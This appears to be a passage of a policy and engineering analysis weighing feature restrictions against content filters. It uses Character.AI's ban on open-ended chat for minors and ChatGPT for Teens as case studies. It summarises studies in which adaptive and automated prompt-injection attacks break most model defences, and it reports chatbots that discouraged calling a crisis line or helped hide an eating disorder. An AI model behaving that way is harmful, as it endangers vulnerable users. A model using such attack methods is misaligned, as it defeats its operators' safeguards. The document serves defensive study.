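**Memory that users can inspect** protects them better against entries planted by outsiders than against harmful entries they want to keep. A user may notice a strange new payment address in a list of ten saved facts, but probably not in a list of 500. The software can help by showing where each entry came from and asking for confirmation only when an entry would affect money, recipients or permissions. These measures don't help a user who wants the harmful entry, such as an AI companion's promise that it and the user will always be together.

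**Barring untrusted sources from memory** deals with planted instructions more directly. The software saves only what the user has typed and discards anything the agent learned from websites, emails or files. It has to track where text came from, as CaMeL does, instead of letting the model decide what to save. If a user pastes in a stranger's email, however, the software will still treat the stranger's words as the user's own.

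This rule makes an agent considerably less useful for keeping track of correspondence, because the agent can't save a client's new phone number from the client's own email. An operator could instead store such facts in restricted fields, such as a phone number field that accepts only digits.

None of these options limits total use. To limit it, an operator can suggest breaks, as ChatGPT does during very long sessions, or set a daily maximum, as Character.AI did with a temporary two-hour limit for minors. Users can ignore the suggestions and get around a maximum by using a second account or another service. A maximum also restricts homework help as much as conversation with a companion, so an operator that offers both should apply it only to the companion.

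## Removing open-ended AI chat for minors

Character.AI's two-hour limit for minors lasted less than four weeks. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. In open-ended chat, users can type anything and an AI character replies in its own words. OpenAI, which faces at least a dozen lawsuits over similar harms, kept open-ended chat for teenagers. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which limits what the chatbot may say to them. The products differ, since Character.AI offers companionship with invented characters and many teenagers use ChatGPT for homework, but the two companies provide the closest available comparison between restricting the format and filtering content.

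### From filters to removal at Character.AI

Character.AI tried filtering first. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of intimate conversations with its characters. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that reporters shortly afterwards found characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a tester from contacting a crisis line. The company later hid some characters from accounts registered to minors. But Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* reported that the same characters still worked on an account registered to an adult, which a child could open by giving a false age.

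A perfect reviewer would have blocked the reply about the crisis line, so that failure only supports building a better filter. Character.AI gave a different reason for removing chat, citing questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The perfect-reviewer test rests on the same reasoning, which applies well to emotional dependence. The company may also have had less principled motives, since it was facing several lawsuits and a federal inquiry. Futurism's *Scratch That* points out that the announcement cited no internal safety research.

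### How Stories works

On the day it began removing chat, Character.AI released a replacement called Stories. A teenager picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the software generate one, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. The software then produces an illustrated story that stops at fixed points, where the teenager chooses one of three actions. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reviews a ready-made tale about a vampire princess working in a café, compares it to a Choose Your Own Adventure book, and finds it a bit restrictive.

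A choice among three actions carries at most log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. Ten choices give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes through a story, but they send the system only about 16 bits from the teenager, far too little to tell a character about a bad day at school. The premise leaves a much larger channel open, because a teenager can type personal troubles into it and have the characters act them out. Character.AI could close this channel by offering only ready-made or generated premises, but teenagers who like inventing their own could no longer do so.

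Stories prevents a teenager from confiding in a character and getting an answer, which is probably the main thing dependence on a companion requires. It also prevents a user from steering a character into sexual roleplay one message at a time. But it doesn't restrict what the software writes between the choices. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in January, about six weeks after the ban, alleges that Stories shows minors explicit relationships and violence. This is an allegation, not a test result, but nothing in the format would prevent such content, so Stories still needs a content filter.

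Some of the old product's appeal also remains. Teenagers can replay a story with the same favourite characters, share the endings in a feed, and use features that generate images and videos. They could spend as many hours on these as on chat.

### What ChatGPT for Teens allows

ChatGPT for Teens is not a separate model. It consists of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Teenagers can still ask it almost anything in their own words:

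| | Character.AI, since November 2025 | ChatGPT for Teens, since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | Not available | Available |
| Fiction | Stories, with three choices at each point | Free text, but no first-person sexual or violent roleplay |
| Relationship with the user | Characters can't converse with the user | The model should not call itself a friend, use romantic language or suggest that it has feelings |
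| Schoolwork | No dedicated feature | Study mode, which gives hints and questions before answers |
| Limits on time | None on Stories in the announced plan | Break reminders, and quiet hours that a teenager or parent can set |
| Alerts to parents about a crisis | No private chat to monitor | Sent in "limited high-risk situations" |

Most of these safeguards depend on judging what someone has written. The rules against posing as a friend are a partial exception because they address a kind of relationship rather than a list of forbidden subjects. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as trying to prevent that kind of relationship. But the model still has to apply these rules to every reply it writes, whereas quiet hours are a true format restriction.

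### Common Sense Media's test

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026. After the launch on 18 August, it checked that its accounts were in the new mode and ran the same prompts again. Adult testers posing as teenagers used more than 4,000 prompts in total. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 7 October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

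Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before the launch. In other ways its answers got worse. Clinical reviewers had marked the prompts that called for a crisis resource, and Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, gives these results:

| Reply to a prompt that called for a crisis resource | Before launch | After launch |
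|---|---|---|
| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |

A ten-point fall could be due to chance if there were few prompts. If the two rounds were independent samples, each would need about 150 replies for a fall from 33% to 23% to be statistically significant. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the rounds, so the teen mode might not have caused the decline. The level after the launch matters more to a parent. By the Institute's broader measure, ChatGPT left out more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have given.

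The parental alerts performed worst. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, in conversations of up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Four alerts arrived during the wider testing, all for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, they would miss a teenager who mentions a crisis for the first time.

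ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Fowler, who works at the Institute, replied that OpenAI had revealed only after the tests that activation on a newly linked account can take several hours, and that alerts still failed well after that period. The delay could explain some of the missing alerts, but not why ChatGPT named hotlines so rarely, since that doesn't depend on a link to a parent. The delay is also a weakness, because some parents will link an account on the day they become worried.

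Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The Institute says it has full editorial independence. This funding would be a more obvious concern if the verdict had been favourable. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stronger protection of children, which could make its judgements harsher, so the figures deserve more weight than the overall rating.

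The limits on study time failed for a simpler reason. When a parent sets Study Hours, ChatGPT adds the prefix "@study" to the teenager's message, and the teenager can delete it to leave Study mode. ChatGPT also offered a "Show me the answer" button 43% of the time during Study Hours. OpenAI could have enforced Study mode on its own servers, where a teenager can't edit it, just as an agent's operator should enforce network limits outside the agent.

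Common Sense Media's assessment of Character.AI dates from April 2025, before the ban, and there is no comparable before-and-after test of the ban. It would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI's approach is worse because it has more documented failures. A test of crisis replies would be meaningless for a service that gives none. Removing chat prevents both good and bad answers to a teenager in crisis.

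### Age checks as the shared weak point

Both approaches protect only users whom the company identifies as minors. Before the ban, Character.AI asked new users for a date of birth and accepted the answer. While the company was preparing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a false age.

Along with the ban, Character.AI built a model that estimates a user's age, partly from the characters the user chooses to talk to, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Adults whom the model misclassifies as minors can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* also describes this combination of in-house and outside tools.

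A model that flags likely minors produces false positives, as a content filter does. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a service has 18 million adults and 2 million minors, and that its model flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would flag 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults, so a third of the people flagged would be adults. Those adults would have to verify their age or lose chat, while the 200,000 minors the model missed would keep it.

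The evidence that minors still reached open-ended chat after the ban is suggestive but weak:

| Source | Date | What it says about minors' access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky Attorney General | January 2026, after the ban | Children can easily get in with a false birth date or other workarounds | An allegation by a party to a lawsuit |
| *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) | April 2026, after the ban | Young people still gain access | Anecdotal, and the passage describes the ban as still to come |
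| Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) | October 2026, after the ban | State attorneys general say users can circumvent the restriction | Reports a court notice from officials who want stricter terms |

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a study of how young people use Character.AI, bases its remark partly on the many young people who share conversations from the service on TikTok. None of these sources gives a success rate. An independent researcher could measure one by opening accounts with false adult birth dates, behaving like a teenager, and recording how long open-ended chat remained available.

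*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, run in December 2025 and January 2026, after Character.AI's ban but before ChatGPT for Teens. Most of the experiments concerned children under 13, whom these services generally don't allow. When the simulated user stated an age or school year, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93–99% of the time. When the user gave only hints, such as a favourite television programme, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% over the course of a chat. None of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child.

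The Youth AI Safety Institute found the same gap after ChatGPT for Teens launched. Over a week, its testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts, with mentions of puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They later stated outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in a reply, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen mode. The software controlling the account evidently did not use information that was available to the model writing the replies.

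Companies have some reason not to look too closely at their users' ages. In the United States, a service with "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13 must get a parent's consent before collecting the child's data. A company that acts on what children say in chat has to admit that it knows how old they are. OpenAI has a reason to be slow to act on a single remark, because an adult might type "I'm 13" in a story or as a joke. But after a week of consistent signals, it could at least have asked for proof of age.

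Removing chat probably makes age checks less reliable, because it gives teenagers a much stronger reason to lie. If a milder teen mode prevents half the harm among minors it recognises, and 60% of minors are honest about their age, it prevents 30% of the harm to minors. A ban that prevents all the harm among recognised minors would prevent 60% if the same minors stayed honest, but less than 30% if more than half of them changed their birth date to get chat back. These numbers are invented, but an operator can estimate the real ones by checking how many users change their age or open a new account in the weeks after a ban.

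### What happened to teenagers who lost chat

Nobody appears to have published data on whether Character.AI's ban improved or harmed teenagers' wellbeing. The company introduced the ban in the United States before other countries, so researchers might have compared teenagers across countries if they had been collecting data on sleep, mood and loneliness at the time.

The closest evidence comes from what young people write about AI companions. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts the model attributed to teenagers were classified correctly, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. Some writers accepted limits on sexual material but objected to losing comfort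 and creative writing as well. One said an app had helped their mental health until it stopped admitting minors. Others wrote that companions had harmed their sleep, schoolwork and friendships.

One user reported a panic attack on waking to find a companion site unavailable. This suggests that sudden removal can hurt users, but also that this user had come to depend on the service in the way the restriction is meant to prevent. The posts come from people who chose to write about their experiences and cover several services and an unknown mix of dates, so they can't show which reaction was more common after November 2025.

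It is also unclear where the teenagers went. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which argues for new legislation, warns that they may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. It bases this on the popularity of romantic and sexual roleplay apps, not on tracking former Character.AI users. Studies of displacement from other platforms give some idea of how likely this is, but a teenager attached to one character may behave differently from someone leaving a social network.

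There are also no reliable figures on how many users the company lost. About 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18 before the ban, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. SiliconANGLE expected all of these minors, about 2 million people, to leave. But some will have stayed for Stories, and others may have claimed to be adults. The 10% figure is also doubtful because it depends on the company knowing users' ages. The state attorneys general argue that Character.AI probably recorded many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025.

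### The bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, almost a year after announcing the ban. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs, along with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. According to the company's filings, as reported in Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

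The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), refers to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and doesn't mention the ban. Losing teenage users might have been part of the operational problems, but the timing alone isn't evidence of that. Their departure could have helped or hurt the company's finances, because chat was free for most users, so each teenager who left reduced the audience but also saved the cost of running a model.

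Character.ai planned to complete a sale by the end of November or early December, and to close the platform if it received no acceptable offer. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A licence lets the technology continue in another product even if the original service closes.

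The ban was also limited because Character.AI had adopted it voluntarily. Ahead of a possible sale, the state attorneys general filed a notice telling the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse the ban at any time. They asked that any buyer keep restrictions on minors' open-ended chat and use age checks that don't rely only on a stated birth date. The notice reserves their right to object to a sale but doesn't bind a buyer.

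### Which laws restrict the format

American lawmakers have proposed both kinds of safeguard, but the clearest format restrictions have not become law at the federal level or in California:

| Measure | What it does | Type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, a federal bill | Would bar minors from AI companions and require age verification | Format restriction with an age check | Introduced in October 2025; not law |
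| California's AB 1064 | Would have barred companion chatbots for children unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms | Conditional format restriction | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Requires procedures for suicidal users, limits on sexual material for known minors, and reminders to take breaks | Mostly content and conduct | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Requires procedures for suicidal users and reminders that the companion is not human | Conduct | In force since November 2025 |

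Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI announced its ban. As of 30 November 2026, no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. State legislatures have been active in this area and the table does not cover all of their laws, so a company has to check the rules wherever it has users.

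The break reminders that California requires are easy to ignore. A ban on AI companions is much stronger, but it is hard to define which systems it should cover. A law limited to companion apps will miss the many children who rely on general assistants for personal advice, while a law covering every system that can hold a friendly conversation will also take away a homework tutor.

Americans for Responsible Innovation favours a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to minors and publish the results of safety tests. Companies could choose between filtering content and removing a feature, which would be useful where the better choice varies by product. However, they would often learn whether their choice was reasonable only when a court ruled on it.

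### Objections about help and speech

The strongest practical argument against removal is that some teenagers have nobody else to talk to when they need help. In the Reddit posts, teenagers described unavailable parents, friends who didn't know what to say, and professionals who required an appointment. One used a chatbot to try out different pronouns, and another to practise telling a crush about their feelings. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of parenting and teenage forums, found similar accounts from parents of children with autism or ADHD, who valued conversation without social pressure. The study also found a chatbot that had told a teenager they were worthless and another that had helped a child hide an eating disorder.

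These accounts show that open-ended chat helps some young people, but they don't show that a service with Character.AI's safety record was a good place to get that help. A teenager who loses an AI character can still use a general assistant, although Common Sense Media's results suggest that the assistant may not reliably direct them to a crisis service either. The accounts are therefore a much stronger argument against removing open-ended chat from every chatbot than against removing it from one.

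Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, supported the ban as a first step but told Nolan that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. Character.AI did reduce the daily limit in stages. According to the research firm Sacra, it also arranged emotional support and a guided way of leaving the service through two outside organisations, Koko and ThroughLine. It is unknown whether this was enough, because there are no outcome data. Jain also objected that the ban did nothing for adults, who can become dependent on the same design.

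Another objection is based on free speech. A company can remove a feature from its own product, but a government that requires the removal may restrict what minors are allowed to say and read. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because minors have free-speech rights of their own. Whether a chatbot's replies count as speech is less certain. In May 2025 the judge in the Florida mother's case declined to rule at that early stage that they do, and the parties later settled.

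Even if the replies are not protected, the teenager's own messages probably are, and so is much of what adults write. An age requirement affects adults too, since they have to prove they are not children. One Reddit user stopped using a platform when it asked for a face check, fearing that hackers might identify them. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he wrote that its restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban on minors' use of conversational AI. A narrower law could avoid part of this problem by restricting persistent companion characters but not ordinary questions or schoolwork, though someone would still have to decide when an assistant had become a companion.

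## Comparing capability loss with the difficulty of bypass

The dispute over chat for minors is largely about how much useful conversation a ban takes away and how much harm it prevents. Lawmakers mostly have to guess at both. An operator can estimate them better because it has usage logs and can test a restriction on some users, or pay people to attack it, before applying it to everyone.

### Measuring capability loss

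To estimate the capability loss, the operator should measure the share of legitimate sessions that use the feature and how many tasks people complete in those sessions with and without it. Suppose 40% of sessions use web search, and people in those sessions complete 80% of their tasks with search but only 20% without it. Removing search cuts their completed tasks by three quarters. If every session is worth the same, the loss across the service is 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%.

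The comparison should use randomly chosen users, because people who volunteer to give up a feature probably need it least. It also needs enough sessions, about 1,100 in each group to reliably detect a drop in task completion from 80% to 75%. A benchmark can replace live users if its tasks resemble theirs, but the same restriction can leave an AI agent completing almost as many tasks on one benchmark and less than half as many on another.

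Heavy use of a feature doesn't prove that it helps. In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of the month over privacy concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria, France and Spain, using the public activity of more than 36,000 people on the code-hosting site GitHub. Over the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to produce any output on a given day. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though over a longer period they resolved fewer reported problems. One explanation is that beginners had lost more time to ChatGPT's faulty code than they saved by using it. Today's models write much better code, so a similar ban could have a different effect now, but the study is still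 a reason to measure the loss from a restriction instead of inferring it from usage.

An average loss of 30% could also mean either that everyone loses a little or that three users in ten lose everything. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 occasions on which a company closed, changed or restricted an AI companion, including Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. For the 19 with enough data, they ran classifiers on 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, written from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used three unrelated Reddit communities to check for general trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% after a change. The odds for suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, but the margin of error included zero.

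When a change removed something users relied on to sustain the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression were 46% higher than after other changes. The odds of loneliness were 49% higher when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, though this gap narrowed over the following days. These figures are based on what people wrote. They don't show how many people became ill, because anyone mourning a companion will use sad words. The sample also overrepresents controversial changes, because most were included only if they had provoked complaints.

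Do and colleagues recommend that companies check four things before making a change: whether it interrupts the relationship, whether it affects especially vulnerable people, whether users get adequate notice, and whether they get help with the transition. Notice and help can reduce the harm to honest users without weakening the restriction. Yet in 22 of the 30 cases the company offered no practical help, and in 20 it did not give adequate notice.

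### Measuring bypass cost

To measure how hard a restriction is to bypass, an operator needs testers who adapt their attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. An operator also needs to know the effort required, so each test should have a stated limit on time, money or attempts.

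*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one way to measure how hard safeguards are to bypass. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each tester on a team tries to get the model to fulfill them. The developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours each tester has spent, adjusts the curves for measures tested separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates a trend from them. The AI Security Institute presents this as one way to connect tests of safeguards with decisions about release. To test a restriction on format, the testers would attempt the harmful outcome itself, such as getting a planted document out of the company, by any route they can find.

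In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine configurations designed to keep a model from revealing secrets, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary software, which examined each reply before the user saw it, had no leaks in 15,000 attempts. If those attempts had been independent, the true leak rate would be below about 0.02%, but they built on one another, so the evidence is weaker. The successful check was a filter, so some filters can withstand a persistent attacker, though looking for a known secret is probably much easier than judging whether a text is harmful.

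Testers can only try the routes they think of, so the operator also needs a written list of residual channels. For each remaining feature, the list should record who can enter information, who can see the output, how much can pass through in a day, and what software enforces the limit. The operator should review the list whenever the service gains a feature, even one that seems as unrelated to the restriction as furniture did to chat in Toontown.

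### The comparison

Suppose a service receives A harmful attempts over some period, each of which would do harm H if it succeeded, and B legitimate sessions, each worth v. A filter misses a share m of the harmful attempts and blocks a share f of the legitimate sessions. A restriction fails against a share r of the harmful attempts, displaces a share d to other services, where they do the same harm, and removes a share c of the value of the legitimate sessions.

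The filter then costs A·H·m in harm and B·v·f in lost usefulness. The restriction costs A·H·(r + d) and B·v·c. Restriction is better when

A·H·(m − r − d) > B·v·(c − f).

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful attempts and 1,000,000 legitimate sessions worth 1 unit each. The filter blocks 0.5% of legitimate sessions. The restriction fails against 0.1% of harmful attempts, displaces another 0.5%, and removes 30% of legitimate value. These numbers are all assumed. The right-hand side is 1,000,000 × (0.30 − 0.005) = 295,000. If the filter misses 2% of harmful attempts, the left-hand side is 1,000 × H × 0.014 = 14H, so the restriction is worthwhile only if H is more than about 21,000. If the filter misses 90%, as it might against a determined attacker, the left-hand side is 894H and the threshold falls to about 330.

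These thresholds are easier to interpret in dollars. If a legitimate session is worth 10 cents, the restriction is worthwhile if a successful attempt causes more than about $2,100 of harm in the first case and $33 in the second. A rude reply from a shop's chatbot probably causes less harm than either amount, while emptying someone's bank account may cause more than both.

Changing c or d gives quite different answers:

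| Assumption changed | Threshold for H if the filter misses 2% | Threshold for H if it misses 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21,000 | 330 |
| Restriction removes 5% of legitimate value (c = 0.05) | 3,200 | 50 |
| Restriction removes 60% (c = 0.60) | 42,500 | 670 |
| 1.5% of harmful attempts move elsewhere (d = 0.015) | 74,000 | 330 |
| 30% move elsewhere (d = 0.30) | Restriction never pays | 490 |

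Displacement matters most when the filter is already good. A filter that misses 2% leaves little harm for a restriction to prevent, so even slight displacement can cancel the benefit.

The formula also leaves out people who go elsewhere after a filter blocks them, and an operator who counts displacement only for the restriction will make the filter look better than it is. If a share s of blocked attackers moves to another service whichever safeguard stops them, the difference between the safeguards is (m − r)(1 − s), so d should be (m − r)s. In the example with a 2% miss rate, d = 0.005 means that s is about 26%. Applying the same share to the determined attacker raises the threshold from 330 to about 445.

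Most services face a mixture of attackers. A filter might miss 2% of casual attempts and 90% of determined ones. If 95% of attempts are casual and 5% are determined, the average miss rate is 6.4%. The threshold is then about 5,100, a quarter of what it would be with only casual attackers. The operator therefore needs some idea of who is attacking, even if most attempts are casual.

Some inputs are much easier to estimate than others. The operator can get B from logs, f from a sample of blocked sessions, and a reasonable estimate of c from a randomised trial. Tests can estimate m and r for a stated budget, but the results depend on how closely the testers resemble real attackers. A is uncertain because successful attempts often go unnoticed, and d is usually a guess because the operator can't see what people do on other services. H and v also require judging how bad one person's injury is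 compared with another's inconvenience.

The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, made such a judgement explicit when it calculated that laws requiring age checks on adult websites would pass a constitutional test only if they deterred more than 25 minors for every adult they deterred. This assumes that adults' rights and the prevention of harm to minors have equal weight. Giving more weight to protecting minors would lower the ratio. An operator should also state its weights, and check whether its decision changes when A, H or d is ten times larger or smaller. If the decision doesn't change, better estimates aren't worth paying for.

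### What studies of displacement found

Adult websites provide the best measurements of how people respond to access restrictions. Since 2023, 25 American states have required these sites to verify users' ages. Pornhub, the largest, blocked access from most of those states, while two of its main competitors ignored the laws. Users could switch to a competitor or use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be somewhere else.

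Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied how Google searches changed after states passed age verification laws. They estimated what would have happened without a law by using a synthetic control, a weighted combination of states that hadn't passed one. Three months after the laws, searches for the main compliant site were down 51%, while searches for a large site that ignored the laws were up 48.1% and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. These percentages have different starting levels, so they can't be used to calculate how many people moved to a noncompliant site or a VPN and how many stopped.

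Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from about 550,000 people, including visits made through a VPN. They compared people in states where Pornhub had blocked access with people in states where it had not, before and after each block. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the rest, 10 moved to unrestricted sites, 10 stopped, and 30 continued on the restricted sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs.

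For the sites that did restrict access, r was about 0.6 and d about 0.2, and the restriction prevented only a fifth of the use. With those values, the restriction in the worked example could never beat a filter that misses 2%, and H would have to exceed 2,950 to justify it against a determined attacker. The 2,950 figure is probably too high, because honest users also bypass a weak restriction and so lose less than 30%.

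Brown and colleagues observed only adults, and the use was legal for most of them, so they measured how people adapt, not how much harm the laws prevented. They also couldn't see private browsing. Their indirect evidence about minors was inconclusive. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, but desktop use fell more in households with children than in households without them.

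The high failure rate partly reflects how sites enforce the rules. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites with two commercial VPN services. One site appeared to detect and block the VPNs, and two others checked everyone's age regardless of location. On the rest, a visitor could get past the location-based checks in a single step.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025, also seems easy to avoid. *Why Bans Fail* reports a survey of 746 Australian teenagers four months later, in which only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied. Teenagers in the survey said they would leave only after about two thirds of their peers had. A study of more than 4,000 families by the country's online safety regulator found that teenagers' use fell only from 86% to 81% in the first three months, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian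 teens are still on social media*.

Total activity can also fall while the people who remain behave worse. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. Reddit had banned r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. It had stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which is close to a format restriction. The researchers compared the 120 days before and after each measure, fitting a separate trend line to each period and measuring the jump between them:

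| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Daily posts | Down 55% | Down 73% |
| Posts per active user | Up 31% | Up 123% |
| Toxic share of posts about the community's favourite targets | Up 42% | No significant change |

Posts per user rose because the most active users were more likely to move. When the researchers matched usernames across the old and new sites, they found that users typically posted less than before, by about 43% for r/The_Donald and 31% for r/Incels. If r/The_Donald had 45% as many posts after the move and each was 1.42 times as likely to be toxic, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about a third (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). This estimate is rough because the toxicity figure covers only some of the posts. An operator should therefore multiply the number of people who move by the harm each does afterwards.

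How far these results apply to AI services depends on the harm. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can try another company's model or download one, and doesn't need to persuade a community to come along, so displacement may be easier than it was for the Reddit communities. People also seem willing to go to some trouble to keep an AI service. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians turned to VPNs and encrypted routing soon after the ChatGPT ban.

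Prompt injection is different because the attacker wants a particular victim's data. If the victim's assistant can't send anything out, the attacker gains nothing by opening an account with a rival. Displacement occurs only if the victim moves to a less restricted assistant, so it depends on how annoying honest users find the restriction. This links d to c, so an operator who removes too many capabilities may increase both.

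AI companions are probably somewhere in between. A teenager can open another companion app in minutes, but it may not have the same character or their shared history. The Australian results may also overstate how many would try, because a companion service can be useful to a teenager without friends on it.

### How exceptions weaken a restriction

A restriction that works at launch can weaken without anyone deciding to abandon it. A large customer needs an exception, an engineer adds an off switch for testing, or a new app connects to the same model without the old limits. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, for example, can be turned off for one chat and doesn't cover OpenAI's coding agent.

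Exceptions that look harmless individually can together allow more harm than the filter would. In the worked example, the restriction fails against 0.1% of harmful attempts. Three exceptions that each let through another 0.5% would raise that to 1.6%. Adding the 0.5% that moves elsewhere gives 2.1%, compared with the 2% the filter misses. Most honest users would still be without the feature.

Operators can detect a bypass of a format restriction more easily than a filter's misses. If an agent is supposed to have no network access, a single outgoing request in the log shows that something is wrong, whereas a filter's log doesn't show which of the messages it passed were harmful. The log has to cover the whole system, since a forgotten entry point may not report to the same place.

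The operator can find such entry points by running a harmless version of the forbidden action each day through every app, programming interface, old software version and partner service. For example, an automatic test could ask the agent to send a dummy file to an outside address the operator controls, and alert staff if it arrives. Network records and billing data are better sources for the list of entry points than staff's memory, because they may reveal services everyone has forgotten.

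Each exception should have a named owner, a reason and an expiry date, so that someone has to request it again. If there is an off switch, administrators should track how often people use it and for what. If 2% of sessions have the protection off but those sessions contain half the confidential files, the restriction protects much less than the 2% suggests. Frequent use may also mean that the restriction blocks something people need for ordinary work. A narrow permission for that work would then be safer than a switch that turns off all protection.

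In organisations that use Lockdown Mode, a person's Lockdown role still applies even if another of their roles grants the blocked capability, according to OpenAI. An administrator has to remove the person from the Lockdown role to restore access. This is a sensible default because it prevents administrators from accidentally lifting the restriction when they grant an unrelated role.

### Combining restrictions and filters

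Most operators can use both safeguards, although the comparison so far treats them as alternatives. They can remove the feature that creates the risk of severe harm, filter the content that remains, and restore the feature where it is needed and the risk is lower.

An email assistant could start without the ability to send anything outside the company. A filter would check incoming messages for injected instructions and outgoing drafts for abuse. It might miss some, but a miss could no longer send a confidential file to a stranger. The operator could then restore outside email in three ways:

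- **By user:** a sales team gets it, while staff who handle medical records don't.
- **By task:** the user names a recipient, and the assistant may write to that address until the task is finished.
- **By level of trust:** the assistant may send freely until it reads text from an outsider, and after that it needs approval.

OpenAI's advice on connecting apps to ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode also uses levels of trust. OpenAI advises against giving untrusted apps any access. For trusted apps, it considers reading less risky than writing, but warns that an attacker may want to steal the data an app reads.

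Restoring access selectively can make the restriction compare much more favorably. Suppose the operator in the worked example restores the feature to users who pass vetting, and that this recovers two thirds of the lost value. The loss c falls from 0.30 to 0.10. Suppose also that vetted users make 10% of harmful attempts, and that the filter misses 2% of these. This raises the restriction's failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, to 0.3%. The threshold for H falls from about 21,000 to 7,900. Against determined attackers, with the filter missing 90%, it falls from 330 to about 120.

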